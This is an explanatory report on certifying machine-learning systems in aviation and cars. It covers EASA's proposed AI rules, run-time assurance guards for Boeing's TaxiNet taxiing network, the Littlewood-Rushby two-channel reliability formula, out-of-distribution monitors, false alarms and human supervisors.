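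EASA presents the concept paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. Its first proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the specifications as new, technology-neutral requirements rather than adaptations of existing rules. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people.

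*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In its September paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA suggests asking applicants how they have verified that a model generalises, but gives no numerical limit for the error. Under its approach, the evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. A tool may not need separate approval if someone fully and independently checks its output.

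In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which extends it to systems that may operate with no person present, and invited comments until 12 August. The aviation industry's own standard for developing and certifying products that use AI, ED-324, is still under development at EUROCAE (2026), the European body responsible for it. Until formal rules are in place, EASA can apply the concept paper's objectives through the conditions it sets for individual certification projects.

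## Aircraft taxiing with a simple guard over a network

If a network can't meet the failure limit for its task, engineers may still be able to use it with a guard, a simpler component that monitors the system in operation and switches to a safe action when something goes wrong. This approach is called run-time assurance. Several research teams have tried it on aircraft taxiing, often with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway.

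TaxiNet's network takes an image from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and the angle between the centreline and the aircraft's heading. A short formula turns these two numbers into a steering command. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) simulates a Cessna that taxis at 5 metres per second and leaves the runway if it strays 10 metres from the centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports an automatic search that found conditions in which Boeing's network let the aircraft stray from the centreline or leave the runway.

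### Monitors and a safe action

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a guard that Collins Aerospace built for a taxiing network of this kind. The demonstration ran on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the project site Assured Autonomy. The guard doesn't have to steer well. It only has to know roughly where the aircraft is and stop it in time. Three monitors estimate the distance from the centreline:

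- **GPS:** This monitor adds up the aircraft's movements from GPS velocity readings. It is the preferred source.
- **Computer vision:** Conventional software looks for the painted line by its edges and pattern. The guard uses it when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and also to correct the GPS position.
- **Inertial:** This monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the last good estimate. The guard uses it only when the other two are unavailable.

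A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, which helps the guard decide when the aircraft can resume normal taxiing.

One component selects the most reliable estimate. Another, the contingency manager, then commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt, depending on its position and where it would stop if it braked. Suppose the aircraft is 8 metres from the centreline, heading 12 degrees away from it, and needs 15 metres to stop. It would stop 11.1 metres from the centreline, off the runway. At half the speed, it would need only a quarter of the braking distance and would stop 8.8 metres from the centreline. Slowing down early also gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

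The designers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that both components are correct. Such a proof is feasible because they follow a small set of explicit rules.

Collins tested the guard with networks that were deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to taxi at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer presents these as demonstrations and gives no failure rate. By the rule of three, even 100 successful runs would only show that the guard fails in fewer than about 3% of such cases.

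### Two perspectives on assurance

Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach the dependability perspective. Engineers who apply it in its pure form assume that the network could fail at any time, however well it was made, and base the safety argument on simpler components that they can fully analyse. Engineers have long used similar methods for commercial software whose origins they couldn't check. The approach also lets them change the network without undermining the safety argument. Cofer notes that one goal of the industry standard for such guards on unmanned aircraft is to let manufacturers update a complex function without having the whole vehicle certified again.

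From the trustworthiness perspective, engineers instead seek assurance in the network itself through careful training, testing, analysis and built-in restrictions. A better network prevents errors, while a guard can often only stop the vehicle. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, found images that led the aircraft off the runway and retrained the network on them. This made it more robust to known failures, but they warn that retraining can introduce new ones, so engineers have to repeat the search.

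Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to rely on guards. They complain that work on trustworthiness often fails to assess the possible harms realistically or to consider how much confidence those harms require. But they see merit in both perspectives, because many guards need their own network to perceive their surroundings. In practice, engineers have to decide how much to rely on the network.

### The two-channel formula

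Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how to combine partial trust in a complex component with strong trust in a simple one. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it had no faults, but its backup was simple enough that such a claim might be plausible. For a network and a guard, the formula is:

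P(both fail) ≤ P(network fails) × P(guard has any fault)

For the guard, the formula uses the probability that its design contains a fault that could make it fail, rather than its failure rate. A guard without such a fault never fails, so both components can fail together only if the network fails and the guard has a fault. The formula conservatively assumes that a faulty guard fails whenever the network does. The two probabilities can then be multiplied because the guard's design doesn't change between runs, so a difficult run makes the network more likely to fail without making the guard more likely to contain a fault.

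If the network fails on 1 run in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the guard has a fault, the chance that both fail on a given run is at most 1 in 100,000. This figure averages over a 99% chance that the guard always works and a 1% chance that the system fails as often as 1 run in 1,000.

Multiplying two networks' failure rates would not be a valid way to estimate how often both fail. Suppose 1 run in 100 is foggy, and each network fails on a tenth of foggy runs and never in clear weather. Each then fails on 1 run in 1,000 overall, so the product is 1 in 1,000,000. But even if their failures in fog are independent, both fail on 1 run in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as the product suggests.

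The formula is valid only under certain conditions:

- A guard without faults must always prevent the harm, so it needs correct information, the right rule and enough time to act.
- Nothing may defeat the network and the guard together, such as a broken sensor or a requirement that both design teams misunderstood.
- The network's failure rate must come from tests that represent real use.
- The guard's probability of a fault must come from proofs, analysis and tests without a single failure. One failure would show that it has a fault.

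Littlewood and Rushby allow for common causes of failure by adding a separate probability for them. If that probability is 1 in 100,000, the total in the example is about 2 in 100,000. They suggest that assessors should rarely claim a lower figure, and British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends the same limit. Making the network or the guard ten times better would reduce the total only to about 1.1 in 100,000, because the probability of common causes would stay the same.

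The two numbers in the product are also uncertain. Suppose engineers are only 95% confident that the network's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and 95% confident that the guard's probability of a fault is below 1 in 100. A formula in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) shows that the chance of system failure could then be as high as 5%. In this worst case, the engineers are wrong about both numbers at once, and either number could be as high as 1. If they can completely rule out a network failure rate above 1 in 100 and a guard fault probability above 1 in 10, the worst-case chance of system failure falls to about 6 in 100,000.

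The taxiing guard only partly meets the first condition. A GPS receiver that gives a wrong position on 1 run in 100 is certain to fail sometimes, so for a guard that relies on it alone, the second number is 1 rather than 1 in 100, and the formula gives no improvement over the network. The formula suits the selector and the contingency manager, whose rules have been proved, but engineers have to assess the sensors separately.

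### Guards that use the same camera

The taxiing guard's main advantage is that it uses GPS and inertial sensors, which don't depend on the camera. Chakraborty and colleagues tried a guard that relies on camera images. They used a simulator to find positions from which the network would eventually take the aircraft off the runway, then trained a second network to recognise images from those positions and switch to a fallback controller. This guard identified failures better than methods based on the size of the first network's errors or on its uncertainty, partly because not every error in the estimated position takes the aircraft off the runway.

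They also used conformal prediction to guarantee that the detector would catch a chosen share of failures. But the simulator covered only morning, evening and night, each with clear or overcast skies, and the guarantee doesn't extend to other conditions, such as snow. Glare or dirt on the lens could also cause both networks to make errors at once. If this happened on 1 run in 10,000, it would raise the total in the example from 1 to 11 failures per 100,000 runs.

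A guard that shares the camera can still protect against limited errors. *GUARDIAN* (2026) simulated an attacker who steered a taxiing aircraft off the runway by slightly altering its observations. From the same starting point, the aircraft stayed on the runway when it used a safety filter that allowed for a range of possible positions. The filter needed about 0.03 seconds per step, well within the 0.1 seconds between steering commands. The attack was limited in size, so the result is little evidence of how the filter would perform with a completely blinded camera.

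### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also try to detect conditions in which the network is likely to fail. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish monitors that check the operating conditions from those that look for inputs unlike the training data and those that look for signs of error in the network's activity or output. They point out that unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error, because a network can succeed on unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones.

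SafeML detects unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far their statistical distribution is from that of the training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) extends it to a simulated line of vehicles that follow a leader and read speed-limit signs. For each of an image's three colour channels, the system calculates the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that would turn one distribution into the other. It then uses random resampling to estimate the probability of getting a distance at least that large by chance. If that probability is 1% or less for any channel, the system treats the sign reading as unreliable and can fall back to a simpler form of cruise control.

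A test like this can easily miss adversarial examples. Changing a channel's brightness values by one level on average changes the Wasserstein distance between those values and the training data by at most one level. The changes that fooled AlexNet averaged less than two levels, so they would barely change this distance. The test can also reject familiar images. If its statistics are accurate, each channel has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on a familiar image, so the test would reject between 1% and 3% of them.

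A monitor can also check whether the network's outputs are consistent with one another. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method that GPS receivers use to find faulty signals. The network estimates its uncertainty about each runway feature it detects, and the monitor checks for features that don't fit together. This could catch one badly placed runway corner, but probably not an error that moved all the corners consistently.

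### False alarms

A guard that often stops an aircraft unnecessarily may be unusable. Suppose the network fails on 1 run in 10,000 and the guard raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000. Then about ten of every eleven stops are unnecessary, and each may block a runway that another aircraft needs.

False alarms can also be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby describe an American Airlines flight in 1997 on which a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor reset part of the electronics, as designed, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

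Suppressing alarms can also be risky. In 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system used its signal only if both main fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest instead monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier and would probably cause few false alarms.

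### Human supervisors

A human supervisor can recognise problems that no designer thought of, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people tend to either ignore automation or trust it completely. The Uber operator in Tempe was looking at her phone, and a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

Even alert experts can misjudge a situation. In 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737 and smoke entered the cabin. Several instruments correctly showed that the fault was on the left, but the pilots shut down the right engine because it had supplied the cabin air on earlier versions of the aircraft. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died in the crash.

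A human supervisor can't replace the guard in the two-channel formula, because nobody could plausibly claim that a person will never fail. Multiplying the supervisor's error rate by the network's would be justified only if the two tended to fail on different occasions, but fog or a faded line can make both fail.

### Different sensors, narrower conditions and more layers

Using different sensors is the most direct way to avoid a shared blind spot, but it works best when the guard's task is simple. GPS can show that an aircraft is near the edge of a runway, but it can't detect a pedestrian ahead of a car. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a second perception system for cars that draws a safety zone around every object without classifying it. This would avoid the failure in which a car lost track of Elaine Herzberg because its classification of her kept changing. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge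 that the second system would be hard to assure, and that disagreements between the two systems could cause false alarms. Simple emergency braking covers only some dangers. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current braking systems helped prevent rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

Engineers can also narrow the conditions of use until a simple guard is enough. A shuttle bus on its own track doesn't need to recognise other traffic. For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the operating domain into small parts, each with its own guard. For example, the guard could use radar and emergency braking in dense traffic, and longer-range cameras and speed control on highways. Another component would have to reliably recognise which part the car was in.

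In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) express such conditions for a self-parking car as measurable limits on variables including light, rainfall, visibility and speed, then refine the limits automatically using simulations. One resulting rule allows speeds above 57 km/h in heavy rain when visibility is at most 2.6 km, but forbids them when visibility is better. An engineer would expect the reverse, so people need to review automatically learned limits before a guard enforces them.

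A crude guard is more acceptable when other checks can act before it. Nuclear plants typically have a control system for normal operation, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits while it continues to run, and a shutdown system as the last resort. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same arrangement for cars, with a separate AI safety system between the main network and a simple emergency backup.

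Suppose the network fails on 1 taxiing run in 1,000 and a middle layer corrects nine out of ten of these failures. The backup then has to halt the aircraft on only 1 run in 10,000. The safety argument doesn't depend on the middle layer, because the backup would still act if that layer stopped working. The aircraft would then halt ten times as often, and the operator would notice.
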